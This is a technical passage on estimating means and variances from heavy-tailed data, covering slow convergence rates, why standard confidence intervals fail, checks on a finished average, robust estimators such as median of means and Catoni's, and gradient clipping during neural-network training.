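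For a power law with a tail index α between 2 and 4, the sample variance has no finite standard error because the kurtosis is infinite. At α = 3, the error of the sample variance shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

### When the variance is infinite

If α is between 1 and 2, the largest of n values grows like n^(1/α), and a few values of that size determine the error of the total. Dividing by n gives an error in the sample mean that shrinks like

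n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α)).

The generalized central limit theorem, which gives the α-stable limit described earlier, leads to the same rate.

| Tail index α | The error shrinks like | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | n^(−1/6) | 64 times | 1 million times |

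The first row also holds for any distribution with finite variance once the sample is large enough. (A power law with α exactly 2 has infinite variance and is slower by a logarithmic factor.) The required sample size depends on the scale of the tail as well as the rate, but the rate alone shows how little a larger sample helps. At α = 1.2, going from 1,000 to 64,000 examples only halves the typical error.

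Van Parys and Zwart (2026) explain in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* that when only a moment of order α has a known bound, the smallest error an estimator can guarantee with failure probability δ is of order (log(1/δ)/n)^(1 − 1/α). Robust estimators can therefore improve on the sample mean's dependence on δ, but not on its worst-case dependence on n.

In a real network, the infinite-variance rate applies only until samples are large enough to regularly include inputs that reach the upper limit on the gain. In the earlier example, where a signal grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer for a random number of layers, only one input in 38,000 reaches that limit. For samples of a few thousand inputs, the infinite-variance rate therefore still applies in practice, even though the network's variance is finite.

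*How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) proposes a measure, κ, for this range of sample sizes. If M(n) is the mean absolute deviation of a sum of n values, κ is found by fitting M(n) ∝ n^(1/(2 − κ)) between two sample sizes. It is 0 for a Gaussian and 2 − α for an α-stable distribution with α above 1. For a lognormal, κ depends on both β and the sample sizes, so a broad lognormal can behave like an infinite-variance distribution at 100 examples and like a Gaussian at 10 million. For planning a sample, κ is therefore more useful than knowing only that the variance is finite, but estimating M(n) requires either a known distribution or much more data than the planned sample.

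### Why the usual confidence interval fails

The usual 95% interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, which describes the error of the mean when the sample size n is large enough for the distribution. A bound on the variance is not enough to determine how large n must be.

If we assume only that the data have variance σ², Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the mean of n examples differs from the true mean by more than σ/√(nδ) with probability at most δ. Lugosi and Mendelson report that Catoni showed in 2012 that this is close to the best possible guarantee for the sample mean. The error bound therefore grows like √(1/δ) as δ shrinks, compared with only √log(1/δ) for Gaussian data.

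A simple distribution nearly attains Chebyshev's bound. It takes the values +c and −c with probability δ/(2n) each and is zero otherwise. A sample of n contains a nonzero value with probability about δ, and its mean is then wrong by c/n. The variance is σ² = c²δ/n, so c = σ√(n/δ) and the error is σ/√(nδ), which is exactly Chebyshev's bound. One extreme value produces the whole error, whereas a large error in a Gaussian sample requires many values to deviate in the same direction.

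| Failure probability δ | Examples for an error below σ/10, Gaussian data | The same guarantee from the variance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 384 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 663 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,083 | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 1,514 | 1 million |

The gap matters most to someone who computes many averages. In a network with 10,000 channels and δ = 0.1%, about ten of the channel means will have errors larger than their bounds.

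In practice σ is unknown too, and the sample standard deviation is too small in samples that miss the rare values. The interval is then both too short and centred too low. *Remarks on stationary GARCH processes under heavy tail distributions* (2026), a study of simulated financial time series, gives an example in which the estimate of a mean square was further from the true value than the length of the interval around it. Those data are dependent over time, which also makes the problem harder.

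No rule for computing intervals can avoid this for all distributions with finite variance. Suppose all n values in a sample are 1. The population may also contain the value 1 + K/τ with probability τ, which makes its mean 1 + K. If τ is far below 1/n, the sample will almost certainly contain only 1s whatever K is, so no finite interval can cover all the possible means. Bahadur and Savage proved the general result in 1956.

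Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud (2026), in *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data*, measure how close a distribution comes to this extreme. Let ξ be the distance from the mean in standard deviations. Their measure, called f here to keep it apart from the tail index, is the largest number for which

the average of ξ², counting only values with ξ² ≤ nf/log(1/δ), is at least f.

f is roughly the share of the variance that a sample of size n can reveal. The best possible interval has length of order σ√(log(1/δ)/(nf)), as if the sample held only nf examples. For a lognormal at the 10% sample sizes above and δ = 5%, f is about 0.67 at β = 1, 0.26 at β = 5 and 0.08 at β = 10.

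Hammouda and colleagues also prove that f cannot be determined from the data. A valid interval requires assuming a lower limit for f, and it must be as long as that limit requires even if the true f is larger. Their proof uses a distribution with a rare component that contributes most of the variance. At n = 200 and δ = 5%, this component makes up about 1.5% of the population, an average of three examples per sample. About 5% of samples contain none of it and look perfectly Gaussian.

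In the simulations, intervals based on Student's t-distribution, the standard choice for small samples, covered the true mean less often than intended when f was 0.25 or 0.1. The proposed method, which assumed that f was at least 0.25, kept its intended coverage in both cases. Its guarantee did not apply at f = 0.1, where that assumption was false, so it kept its coverage there because its constants are cautious.

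One can build a confidence interval from the data even when the variance is infinite. Blanchet, Glynn and Yang (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, do this for model weights averaged over all training steps. They divide the error of the averaged weights by the root-mean-square length of the gradients. Both quantities contain the same unknown factor, which depends on the tail index, so it cancels. They then use many short training runs to find how large this ratio typically gets. Romano and Wolf used the same idea for ordinary sample means in 1999.

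In simulated linear regressions with a million steps, five weights and noise with α = 1.5, the intervals covered the true weights in 94% to 97% of runs, but they were about 40 to 70 times longer than with Gaussian noise. Blanchet and colleagues then trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, froze it and fitted a logistic regression to its 448 output features. Their intervals had an average coverage of 95.45%, compared with 92.05% for a method that assumes finite variance. Coverage was within the range expected from chance for 93% of the weights with their method and 21% with the other.

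The comparison favours their method somewhat, because they chose the length of the short runs by looking at coverage in the same experiment, and a researcher with one dataset can't observe coverage. Coverage fell when the runs were longer. The theory also assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks don't have. The theory guarantees coverage for one fixed distribution as n grows, but puts no limit on how large n must be, so it is consistent with the impossibility result.

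### Checks on a finished average

Four checks can reveal that an average was computed from too few examples. They use only the values already collected, or a modest number of new ones, so none of them can detect a rare value that is absent from the sample.

The quickest check is the share of the total that comes from the largest value. Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend averaging this share over repeated samples and accepting the sample size once the average falls below a threshold such as 1%. They tested the check on an estimate of the number of self-avoiding paths across a 10 × 10 grid, where the share was above 20% with 1,000 samples and tiny with 100,000. For lognormal data at the 10% sample sizes, the largest value typically makes up about 5% of the total at β = 1, 3% at β = 5 and 2% at β = 10. With a sample of 100 at β = 10, which is far too small, the share is around 40%.

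The largest value's share of the total can be small even when the sample mean is badly wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example with N equally likely values, of which N − 1 are ½ and one is (N + 1)/2, so the true mean is 1. A sample of n values, with n much smaller than N, almost always contains only ½s. Its largest value's share is then 1/n, and its mean is half the true mean. The share can also be small when a group of similar large values, such as those from 50 near-duplicate prompts, makes up most of the total, so it helps to compute the share of the top 1% as well.

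The effective sample size, (Σx)²/Σx², estimates how many equal values would give the same relative error. For the earlier list of 999 ones and a single 10,000, it is 1.2. The square of the estimated relative standard error is 1/(effective sample size) − 1/n, so the effective sample size is not an independent check on that error. When the variance is infinite, Sanz-Alonso suggests instead using a version based on the KL divergence, exp(−Σ w log w) with w = x/Σx, which gives 2.5 for the same list.

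Plotting the running mean against the number of examples shows whether single values move the average. Adding a value x to a mean M of k values changes it by (x − M)/(k + 1). With heavy tails, the curve drifts down between large values and jumps up at each one. The examples should be in random order, because a dataset sorted by source or length can also produce jumps and drifts. A curve that has been flat for a long time may still jump. At β = 10, the values that make up half of the total occur about once in 1,300 examples, so a curve that stays flat for 500 examples is weak evidence that the mean has settled.

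Comparing the means of two random halves of the sample tests whether the result can be reproduced. If the variance is finite, the difference between the half-means has a standard deviation of 2σ/√n, twice the standard error of the full mean. A single dominant value falls into one half and makes the two means differ sharply. If 100 draws from the earlier list include the 10,000, one half has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of about 201. If the draws miss it, both halves have a mean of 1. Repeating the comparison over many random splits adds no information beyond the estimated standard error, because the average squared difference over all splits is exactly four times the square of that estimate. For activations, the split should keep all tokens from one prompt in the same half, or the halves will agree too well.

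If the variance is finite, doubling the sample should change the mean by about 0.7 of the old standard error, and a much larger change shows that the old standard error was too small. Several doublings are more informative, because a mean that keeps rising suggests that larger samples are reaching more of the tail. But the change can become small long before the mean is right. At β = 10, an ordinary sample covers 71% of the mean with 10,000 examples and 77% with 20,000, so doubling raises the estimate by only about 8% and leaves it almost a quarter too low.

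Adding data until a check passes makes the problem worse, because samples without large values pass first. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved a version of this for the estimated variance in importance sampling. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, at which the estimated variance is probably below the tolerance, even though some problems need far more data than others. Their bound on that size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1, so the result establishes the principle but does not give a practical limit.

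They also give an example at realistic sizes, using 100 flips of a fair coin, with weights, to imitate a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity being estimated has a true value of 1. Their formulas give a critical sample size of about 3,700 from the KL divergence and 2.8 million from the variance. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small for all sample sizes up to a million, so it was misleading about the actual error. The largest value's average share of the total correctly showed that the small samples were inadequate. Fixing the sample size in advance, from a pilot estimate of β or from a known limit on the values, avoids the bias that comes from stopping when the average looks stable.

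## Robust estimators of the mean and the variance

One extreme example can distort a sample mean. Several robust estimators limit how far any single value can move the estimate, and some have guarantees that the sample mean lacks. These estimators also change the result when the data are skewed, so the choice between them depends on the quantity to be estimated.

### The choice of target

The right average for a skewed quantity depends on its purpose. Training needs the true mean of the per-example gradients, in which a rare, enormous gradient counts in proportion to its size. A typical value, such as the median, better describes the network on an ordinary input. The mean of the logarithm may be better for studying growth with depth, because log-gains add over layers.

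For a lognormal quantity, the geometric mean (the exponential of the mean logarithm) equals the median. At β = 5, both are 8% of the true mean, and 87% of values lie below the true mean.

The typical value is also much easier to estimate than the mean. At β = 5, the geometric mean has a relative standard error of 10% with 500 examples, while the sample mean needs 15,000. But a researcher who switches to a median or a log scale because the results look more stable is estimating a different quantity, which at β = 5 differs from the true mean by a factor of 12.

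All the estimators below estimate the true mean. The usual standard for them is to be sub-Gaussian, which means that for any distribution with finite variance σ², the error is at most a constant times σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample mean meets this standard for Gaussian data but not in general.

### Three estimators by hand

Suppose a researcher records the gradient norms of twelve examples, in random order:

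3, 1, 2, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 60, 1, 2, 3.

They add up to 84, so the sample mean is 7, which is larger than eleven of the twelve values. The median is 2.

The **median of means** splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. With three groups of four, the averages are 2, 2.5 and 16.5, and the estimate is 2.5. The outlier affects only one average, and a larger outlier would not change the estimate.

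The **trimmed mean** drops the k smallest and k largest values and averages the rest. With k = 1, it drops a 1 and the 60, and the other ten values average 2.3.

To compute the **truncated mean**, we shrink every value beyond a chosen limit to that limit, then average all the values. With a limit of 10, the 60 becomes 10 and the estimate is 34/12, or about 2.8.

The same twelve numbers could come from populations with different means, so whether these answers are better than 7 depends on the population. If one example in 1,000 has a norm of 60 and the rest resemble the other eleven values, the true mean is about 2.24. In that case the sample happened to include a rare value, and all three estimators are far closer to the true mean than the sample mean is. If one example in twelve has a norm of 60, the true mean is 7 and all three are at least 60% too low.

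### Median of means

The guarantee for median of means takes two steps, which Lugosi and Mendelson set out in their survey. Divide n values into k blocks of m = n/k. By Chebyshev's inequality, each block's average lies within 2σ/√m of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median of the averages can be further away than that only if at least half of the blocks are. When each block fails independently with probability at most 1/4, this happens with probability at most e^(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, gives

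error ≤ σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For δ = 0.1%, that means 56 blocks at any sample size. The user supplies only the number of blocks, not an estimate of σ. The running time is close to linear in n, as Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025) note in *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means*.

Estimating many means at once takes more blocks. If all 10,000 channel means in a network should be accurate together with 95% probability, each needs δ = 0.05/10,000, which raises the number of blocks from 24 to 98. Høgsgaard and Paudice extend this argument to infinite families of functions by approximating each family with a finite one, and the logarithm of the finite family's size determines the number of extra blocks.

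Median of means is less accurate than the sample mean on well-behaved data. Minsker and Strawn show that when the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n and the third moment is finite, the variance of its error approaches π/2 times that of the sample mean, so it needs 57% more data for the same typical error. Dang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Optimality in Mean Estimation*, advise against using it in practice for this reason, although they prove that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible in a strong sense. *Efficient median of means estimator* (2023) modifies median of means to bring the constant close to the best possible, assuming slightly more than two finite moments.

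### Trimmed and truncated means

Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove that the trimmed mean is sub-Gaussian when it removes log(4/δ) values, rounded up, from each end of the sample. For δ = 0.1%, that is nine values from each end, whether the sample holds 1,000 values or a million. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) uses a trimmed mean with an explicit error bound to estimate how much a language model's output depends on parts of its context. If the trimmed mean removes log(16/δ) values from each end of a sample of at least 64 log(16/δ) values, its error is at most 7σ√(log(16/δ)/n). At δ = 0.1%, that means removing about ten values from each end of a sample of at least 620.

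Trimming also protects against corrupted data, such as examples with a broken label or a numerical error. If up to a fraction ε of the sample is corrupted, Oliveira and colleagues trim an extra εn values from each end. With finite variance, the corruption then adds an error of order σ√ε (0.1σ at ε = 1%). More data cannot reduce this error, and no estimator can improve on it by more than a constant factor.

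The truncated mean needs a centre and a limit. Truncating around zero makes the result depend on where zero is. For example, adding 100 to all twelve gradient norms while keeping the limit of 10 turns every value into 10. Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces*, fix this by computing a rough pilot estimate from a small part of the sample. They then pull each remaining value to within distance r of the pilot and average the results.

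Their bound shows how to choose r. With finite variance, and once the pilot is accurate, the error is at most about

2.7σ²/r + r log(4/δ)/n.

Lowering r cuts off more of the tail and adds bias (the first term), while raising it lets single values move the average more (the second term). The two terms are equal when r = σ√(2.7n/log(4/δ)), which is 57 standard deviations for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.1%. The best r therefore affects very few values and grows in proportion to √n. If r stays fixed while n grows, the bias doesn't shrink.

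The truncated mean takes little compute and memory because it needs only a running total, which can be updated as new data arrive. But the user must supply a bound on the variance, or on a lower-order moment if the variance is infinite.

### Catoni's estimator and the Lee–Valiant estimator

The sample mean is the number y at which the deviations X_i − y add up to zero. In 2012, Olivier Catoni proposed replacing each deviation with a function of it that grows much more slowly, and solving

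Σ ψ(a(X_i − y)) = 0, with ψ(u) = log(1 + u + u²/2) for u ≥ 0 and ψ(−u) = −ψ(u).

For small u, ψ(u) is almost equal to u, so ordinary values count almost in full. ψ(100) is only about 8.5, so a value that far out has about a twelfth of the influence it would have in the sample mean. The left-hand side decreases steadily as y increases, so bisection finds the solution quickly.

The scale a depends on δ, n and σ². With the right a, the error is at most √(2σ² log(2/δ)/(n − 2 log(2/δ))) with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant √2 is the best possible, since the sample mean of Gaussian data has the same constant. If the user has only an upper bound on σ², the guarantee holds with that bound in place of σ², so a bound four times too high doubles the guaranteed error. Without a bound, the scale has to be chosen from the data, and Catoni describes a procedure for this that is nearly as accurate.

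Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, reach the constant √2 without the variance. Their estimator has three steps:

1. Compute a median of means κ from log(1/δ) groups.
2. Find the number a for which the weights w_i = min(a(x_i − κ)², 1) add up to ⅓ log(1/δ).
3. Return κ + (1/n) Σ (x_i − κ)(1 − w_i).

The weight w_i is the fraction of a value that the estimator discards, and it grows with the square of the distance from κ. For the twelve gradient norms and δ = 5%, log(1/δ) is about 3. Step 1 gives κ = 2.5, as before, and the weights must add up to 1. The value 60 has weight 0.997 and the other eleven share the remaining 0.003, so the estimate is 2.22.

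Lee and Valiant derive the ⅓ from a case where a few values equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so that the number of 1s approximately follows a Poisson distribution. That distribution is skewed to the right, and subtracting ⅓ log(1/δ) from the count makes the error range symmetric. The computation takes linear time.

The constant √2 applies only in the limit where δ and log(1/δ)/n both go to zero. Van Parys and Zwart compare this with Catoni's bound, which is explicit for every n above 2 log(1/δ).

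### What the guarantees are worth

The table expresses each guaranteed error as a multiple of σ/√n, for samples that are large compared with log(1/δ).

| Estimator | User supplies | δ = 5% | δ = 0.1% | δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean, Gaussian data | nothing | 2.0 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Sample mean, any finite variance | nothing | 4.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Median of means | δ | 9.8 | 15 | 21 |
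| Trimmed mean | δ | 17 | 22 | 29 |
| Catoni | δ and σ² | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

At a failure probability of δ = 5%, the sample mean has a better guarantee than median of means, whose guarantee is better only when δ is below about 0.6%. These are worst-case bounds with constants that come partly from the method of proof, so actual errors are usually much smaller. Still, a researcher who needs one average with ordinary confidence gains little from median of means. It is more useful when someone computes thousands of averages and wants none of them to be badly wrong.

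*Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (2026) recounts that the sample mean has the best worst-case rate for expected squared error when the variance is finite. The truncated mean has an advantage on that criterion only when the variance is infinite.

### Bias when the distribution is skewed

Removing extremes equally from both sides of a symmetric distribution does not change its mean. But gradient norms, squared activations and gains are positive and right-skewed, so their large values are not balanced by equally extreme small ones. Any method that discards or shrinks extremes therefore underestimates their mean on average.

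The next table shows the size of the effect for a lognormal with β = 5, 15,000 examples and δ = 0.1%.

| Estimator | Approximate shortfall from the true mean |
|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0% on average |
| Catoni, with the exact variance | 2% |
| Lee–Valiant | 7% |
| Median of means, 56 blocks | 15% |
| Trimmed mean, 9 values from each end | 16% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 79% |
| Median | 92% |

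The trimmed mean removes the nine largest of the 15,000 values, which make up 16% of the expected total. Median of means keeps every value, but each of its 56 blocks has only 268 values, so most blocks contain too few of the rare large values that the mean depends on. The median of the block means therefore falls below the true mean, as the mean of a small sample typically does. Catoni's estimator does best here because it is given the true variance, which at β = 5 is much harder to estimate than the mean.

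These shortfalls shrink as n grows, because the blocks get longer and nine values become a smaller fraction of the sample. Trimming a fixed percentage from a skewed sample leaves a bias that does not vanish as n grows. Even at β = 1, the mean with 10% trimmed from each end converges to a value 25% below the true mean, although Oliveira and colleagues report that it was often among the best estimators in Stigler's 1977 comparison on real datasets.

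### Limits that no estimator escapes

All of the robust estimators above depend on δ. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that this is unavoidable if we assume only that the variance is finite. Suppose each example yields a count, usually zero, and the counts in a sample of n add up to c, a number well above 1. If the true mean is c/n, this is an ordinary sample, and an estimator tuned to a moderate δ must return something close to c/n. If the true mean is 1/n, the same sample has a probability of only about 1/(e · c!). That is still more likely than a sufficiently small δ, so an estimator tuned to such a δ must return something much closer to 1/n, and no single estimate can meet both requirements.

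If the third moment is finite, median of means can use up to about √n blocks, depending on the skew, and a single estimate is sub-Gaussian over a wide range of δ. Oliveira and colleagues prove a similar result for the trimmed mean.

A second limit is that a sample can miss rare values that affect the mean. Suppose one distribution gives +c with probability p and another gives −c with probability p, and both otherwise give zero. With n = 1,000 and p = 0.18%, a sample from either consists entirely of zeros about 16% of the time. Any estimator then returns the same number for both, but their means are pc and −pc, so it is wrong by at least pc for one of them. Devroye and colleagues used this pair to show that no estimator can guarantee an error below σ√(log(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with a given variance.

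For every distribution with a finite mean, Dang and colleagues construct another with a different mean that no test can reliably distinguish from it using n samples. The gap between the two means is proportional to the sum of two terms. The first is how much the mean changes when the most extreme 0.45 · log(1/δ)/n of the probability mass is removed. The second is √(4.5 log(1/δ)/n) times the standard deviation of what remains.

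For the lognormal with β = 5, n = 15,000 and δ = 0.1%, these terms are 10% and 23% of the true mean. The proven gap is only 1/32 of their sum, so the result is more useful for the form of the limit than for its size. The partner's density is at most twice the original's everywhere, so every moment that is finite for the original is also finite for the partner. Assuming that more moments are finite therefore doesn't remove the limit. Assuming a specific shape can, since an estimator by Gupta and colleagues beats the sub-Gaussian rate when the distribution is known to be symmetric.

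If the variance is infinite but a moment of order p between 1 and 2 is finite, median of means still achieves the best possible rate. The number of blocks is chosen in the same way, and the user doesn't need to supply p or the scale of the data (the p-th root of the p-th central moment). The versions of Catoni's estimator for this case require both. But the rate is slow. For p = 1.5 and δ = 5%, the guaranteed error of median of means is 2.6 times the scale with 1,000 examples and 0.26 times the scale with a million.

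### Vectors

A gradient is a vector, and its error is usually measured as a length. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance matrix Σ, which is the variance in the noisiest direction. For Gaussian data, the error of the sample mean is at most

√(tr Σ/n) + √(2λ log(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the second term grows as δ shrinks, and it contains λ instead of the total variance tr Σ. Sub-Gaussian estimators for vectors aim at this form.

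The simplest method computes a median of means for each coordinate separately. To make all d coordinates accurate at once, each needs a failure probability of δ/d, and the error bound becomes √(32 tr Σ log(d/δ)/n). The alternative is to take the geometric median of the block averages, which is the point with the smallest total distance to them. Minsker proposed this method, as did Hsu and Sabato independently.

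The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median can differ a lot. The coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle they form. Their geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as their mean. The difference matters for rare words in a language model, because their input embeddings have zero gradient in most blocks. The coordinate-wise median is then exactly zero, and the embedding is never trained. The geometric median combines the gradients of whole blocks, so it keeps some of the gradient from the blocks where the word appears.

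*Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018), by Prasad, Suggala and colleagues, applies the geometric median of means to gradients. It splits the per-example gradients into 1 + ⌊3.5 log(1/δ)⌋ blocks, averages each block and takes the geometric median. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

11√(tr Σ · log(1.4/δ)/n).

The bound has no explicit factor of d, but it still multiplies tr Σ by log(1/δ). For δ = 0.1%, the method uses 25 blocks. *Quantum Speedups for Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) also describes a version that doesn't require the scale of the noise as an input, with ⌈24 log(1/δ)⌉ blocks, or 166. The two block counts differ by a factor of nearly seven, so it is reasonable to tune the number of blocks.

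Lugosi and Mendelson were the first to prove a sub-Gaussian error bound for every distribution with a covariance matrix. In their estimator, one candidate point beats another if it is closer to more than half of the block averages. The estimator finds the distance from each candidate to the farthest point that it does not beat, and returns the candidate for which this distance is smallest. Its error is at most the larger of 960√(tr Σ/n) and 240√(λ log(2/δ)/n). *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) describes this rate as the best any estimator can achieve, up to constants.

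The constants are large enough to reverse the ranking. The table assumes one million parameters with equal, uncorrelated noise and δ = 0.1%, and gives each bound as a multiple of √(λ/n).

| Estimator | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|
| Sample mean, Gaussian data | 1,004 |
| Truncated mean around a pilot, tr Σ supplied | 9,500 |
| Coordinate-wise median of means | 25,800 |
| Geometric median of means | 29,600 |
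| Sample mean, any finite variance | 31,600 |
| Lugosi–Mendelson | 960,000 |

At this δ, the guarantee for the geometric median of means is barely better than the one for the sample mean, and it is slightly worse than the coordinate-wise guarantee until d reaches several hundred million. Lugosi and Mendelson chose their constants to keep the proof simple, so their theorem describes how the error scales but not how large it is in practice.

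The advantage in scaling is also smaller for gradients than in the table, which uses equal noise. Xie and colleagues found that the k-th largest eigenvalue of LeNet's gradient covariance falls roughly as k^(−1.3). With that spectrum, tr Σ is at most about four times λ, so replacing tr Σ with λ reduces the δ-dependent part of the error by at most a factor of two.

In millions of dimensions, the choice of estimator depends largely on how much computation it needs. The Lugosi–Mendelson estimator as defined is probably intractable. In 2018, Hopkins found a version that runs in polynomial time, and *Robust subgaussian estimation of a mean vector in nearly linear time* (2019) reduced the running time further. *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026) still lists the original estimator among optimal but computationally inefficient methods.

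Computing the geometric median of the block means is a convex problem. A standard method starts from their average, weights each block mean by the inverse of its distance to the current point, takes the weighted average as the next point, and repeats. Every point is a weighted average of the block means, so its distances to them can be computed from their inner products. With 25 blocks there are 325 such products, and once they are computed, the remaining steps take almost no time. Memory is the larger constraint, since 25 block means take up 100 GB for a model with a billion parameters in 32-bit precision.

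To compute a truncated mean, we need to store only the pilot estimate and a running total, but we must also compute each example's distance from the pilot. Truncating around zero takes less computation because it requires only the per-example gradient norms. Gradient clipping in optimizers works this way, usually with a fixed limit.

### Estimating the variance

The variance is an average, so the same methods apply to it. Median of means computes the sample variance within each block and takes the median of the results. For the twelve gradient norms, the block variances are 0.67, 1.67 and 842, so the estimate is 1.67. The sample variance of all twelve is 279.

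This method estimates the true variance, but its sub-Gaussian guarantee requires the squared deviations to have a finite variance, which means the data must have a finite kurtosis. If the kurtosis is infinite, the estimate converges at the slower rate that applies to the mean of infinite-variance data. Squaring also increases the skew, so the estimate falls further short of the true value than an estimate of the mean does.

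The variance can also be estimated from the values left after trimming. Oliveira and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the true variance if slightly more than two moments are finite and the number of trimmed values grows slowly enough. The trimmed mean plus or minus the usual multiple of the resulting standard error is then a valid confidence interval, but this can require an enormous sample. For the lognormal with β = 5 and 15,000 examples, trimming nine values from each end leaves about 10% of the variance. The 95% interval in a typical sample then misses the true mean, running from roughly 78% to 90% of it.

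The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median. For the twelve norms, the median is 2 and the MAD is 1. If the data are Gaussian, multiplying the MAD by 1.48 gives the standard deviation. In general, the MAD measures the spread of the central half of the data, regardless of the tails. For a lognormal, 1.48 times the MAD is 41% of the true standard deviation at β = 1 and 0.9% at β = 5. The MAD is also zero when more than half the values are identical, as happens with a ReLU unit that is inactive on most inputs. It is a good scale for identifying unusual values, but a poor substitute for σ in a standard error.

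The mean and variance of log x estimate μ and β. The variance describes spread as a ratio. For example, when β = 4, about two-thirds of the values lie within a factor of e², or 7.4, of the median. Both summaries require positive values, so a dataset with exact zeros needs a separate count of them.

If the data are lognormal, e^(μ + β/2) estimates the true mean from the mean μ and variance β of the logs. At β = 5, this takes about 1,750 examples for a relative standard error of 10%, while the sample mean takes 15,000. The formula needs fewer examples because it assumes the shape of the tail instead of observing it. For a pure power law with α = 1.2, it gives a mean 46% too low, however large the sample.

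## Robust gradient estimates during training

Training software rarely computes medians of means or trimmed means of gradients. It usually clips instead, which shrinks any gradient longer than a limit c to length c:

clip(g, c) = g · min(1, c/|g|).

Gradient clipping began as a remedy for exploding gradients in recurrent networks and was later used to train GPT-3 and LLaMA (Nekrasova, Sidorov et al., 2026, *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*). It always limits how far one update can move the weights. Whether it also improves the estimate of the full gradient depends on the clipping threshold and on where in the computation clipping is applied.

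### Whole batch, micro-batch or single example

Most programs average the gradients of the whole batch and then clip the average. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the program computes the gradients of micro-batches in turn and adds them up before it updates the weights (gradient accumulation). It can clip each micro-batch gradient before adding it. A program that computes per-example gradients can also clip each one before averaging them.

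The order matters because an outlier can dominate the average before clipping. Suppose a batch of 64 has 63 examples with gradients of length 1 pointing east and one with a gradient of length 1,000 pointing north. With a clipping limit of 1, the gradient estimates are as follows.

| Where clipping happens | East part | North part | Angle from east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.98 | 15.6 | 86° |
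| Average of the whole batch | 0.06 | 1.00 | 86° |
| Eight micro-batches of eight | 0.88 | 0.125 | 8° |
| Each example | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.9° |

Clipping the batch average makes it 16 times shorter, but it still points almost due north, in the outlier's direction, so the 63 ordinary examples hardly affect the update. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging gives the outlier the same weight as any other example. With micro-batches, the outlier distorts only the average of the micro-batch that contains it.

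Which estimate is better depends on how common such examples are in the training data. If one example in a million resembles the outlier, the full gradient points almost due east and clipping each example gives nearly the right answer. If one in 64 does, the full gradient points 86° from east, and clipping each example gives a direction about 85° off.

A limit on gradient length that suits single examples is usually too high for a batch average, because gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. For example, 64 gradients of length 1 in unrelated directions have an average of length about 1/8.

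Per-example clipping came from differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person's data. This method clips each example's gradient to length at most c, sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to c. No example can change the sum by more than c, so the noise can hide whether a given example was in the dataset. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, believe they are the first to propose per-example clipping for improving training under heavy-tailed noise.

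### Choosing the limit

The limit trades bias against variance, as it does for the truncated mean. Zhang and colleagues, who found the long right tail in BERT's gradient noise, derived bounds for both effects. Suppose the per-example gradients have a finite moment of order p, with p between 1 and 2, so that the average of |g|^p is at most σ^p. (Here σ is a scale, and the variance may be infinite.) Only gradients longer than c contribute to the bias, and for those |g| is at most |g|^p/c^(p−1), so the bias is at most σ^p/c^(p−1). The average squared length after clipping is at most σ^p c^(2−p). Averaging n clipped gradients divides the variance by n but does not reduce the bias, so the expected squared error is at most

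σ^p c^(2−p)/n + σ^(2p)/c^(2(p−1)).

The two terms are equal at c = σn^(1/p), where they sum to 2σ² n^(−2(p−1)/p). For p = 1.5 and a batch of 64, c = 16σ, and a batch eight times larger cuts the bound on the squared error by a factor of four.

In practice, people often keep one clipping limit, such as 1, for the whole training run. Nekrasova and colleagues proved that for convex losses, clipped SGD then leaves a gap to the lowest loss, which is determined by the clipping bias and can't be removed by taking more steps. If the noise has tail index α between 1 and 2 and the limit is proportional to K^(1/α) for a run of K steps, the gap instead shrinks like K^(−(α−1)/α), up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem assumes that the probability of noise larger than u is at most a multiple of u^(−α), so it covers a power law with index α, even though that distribution's moment of order α is infinite.

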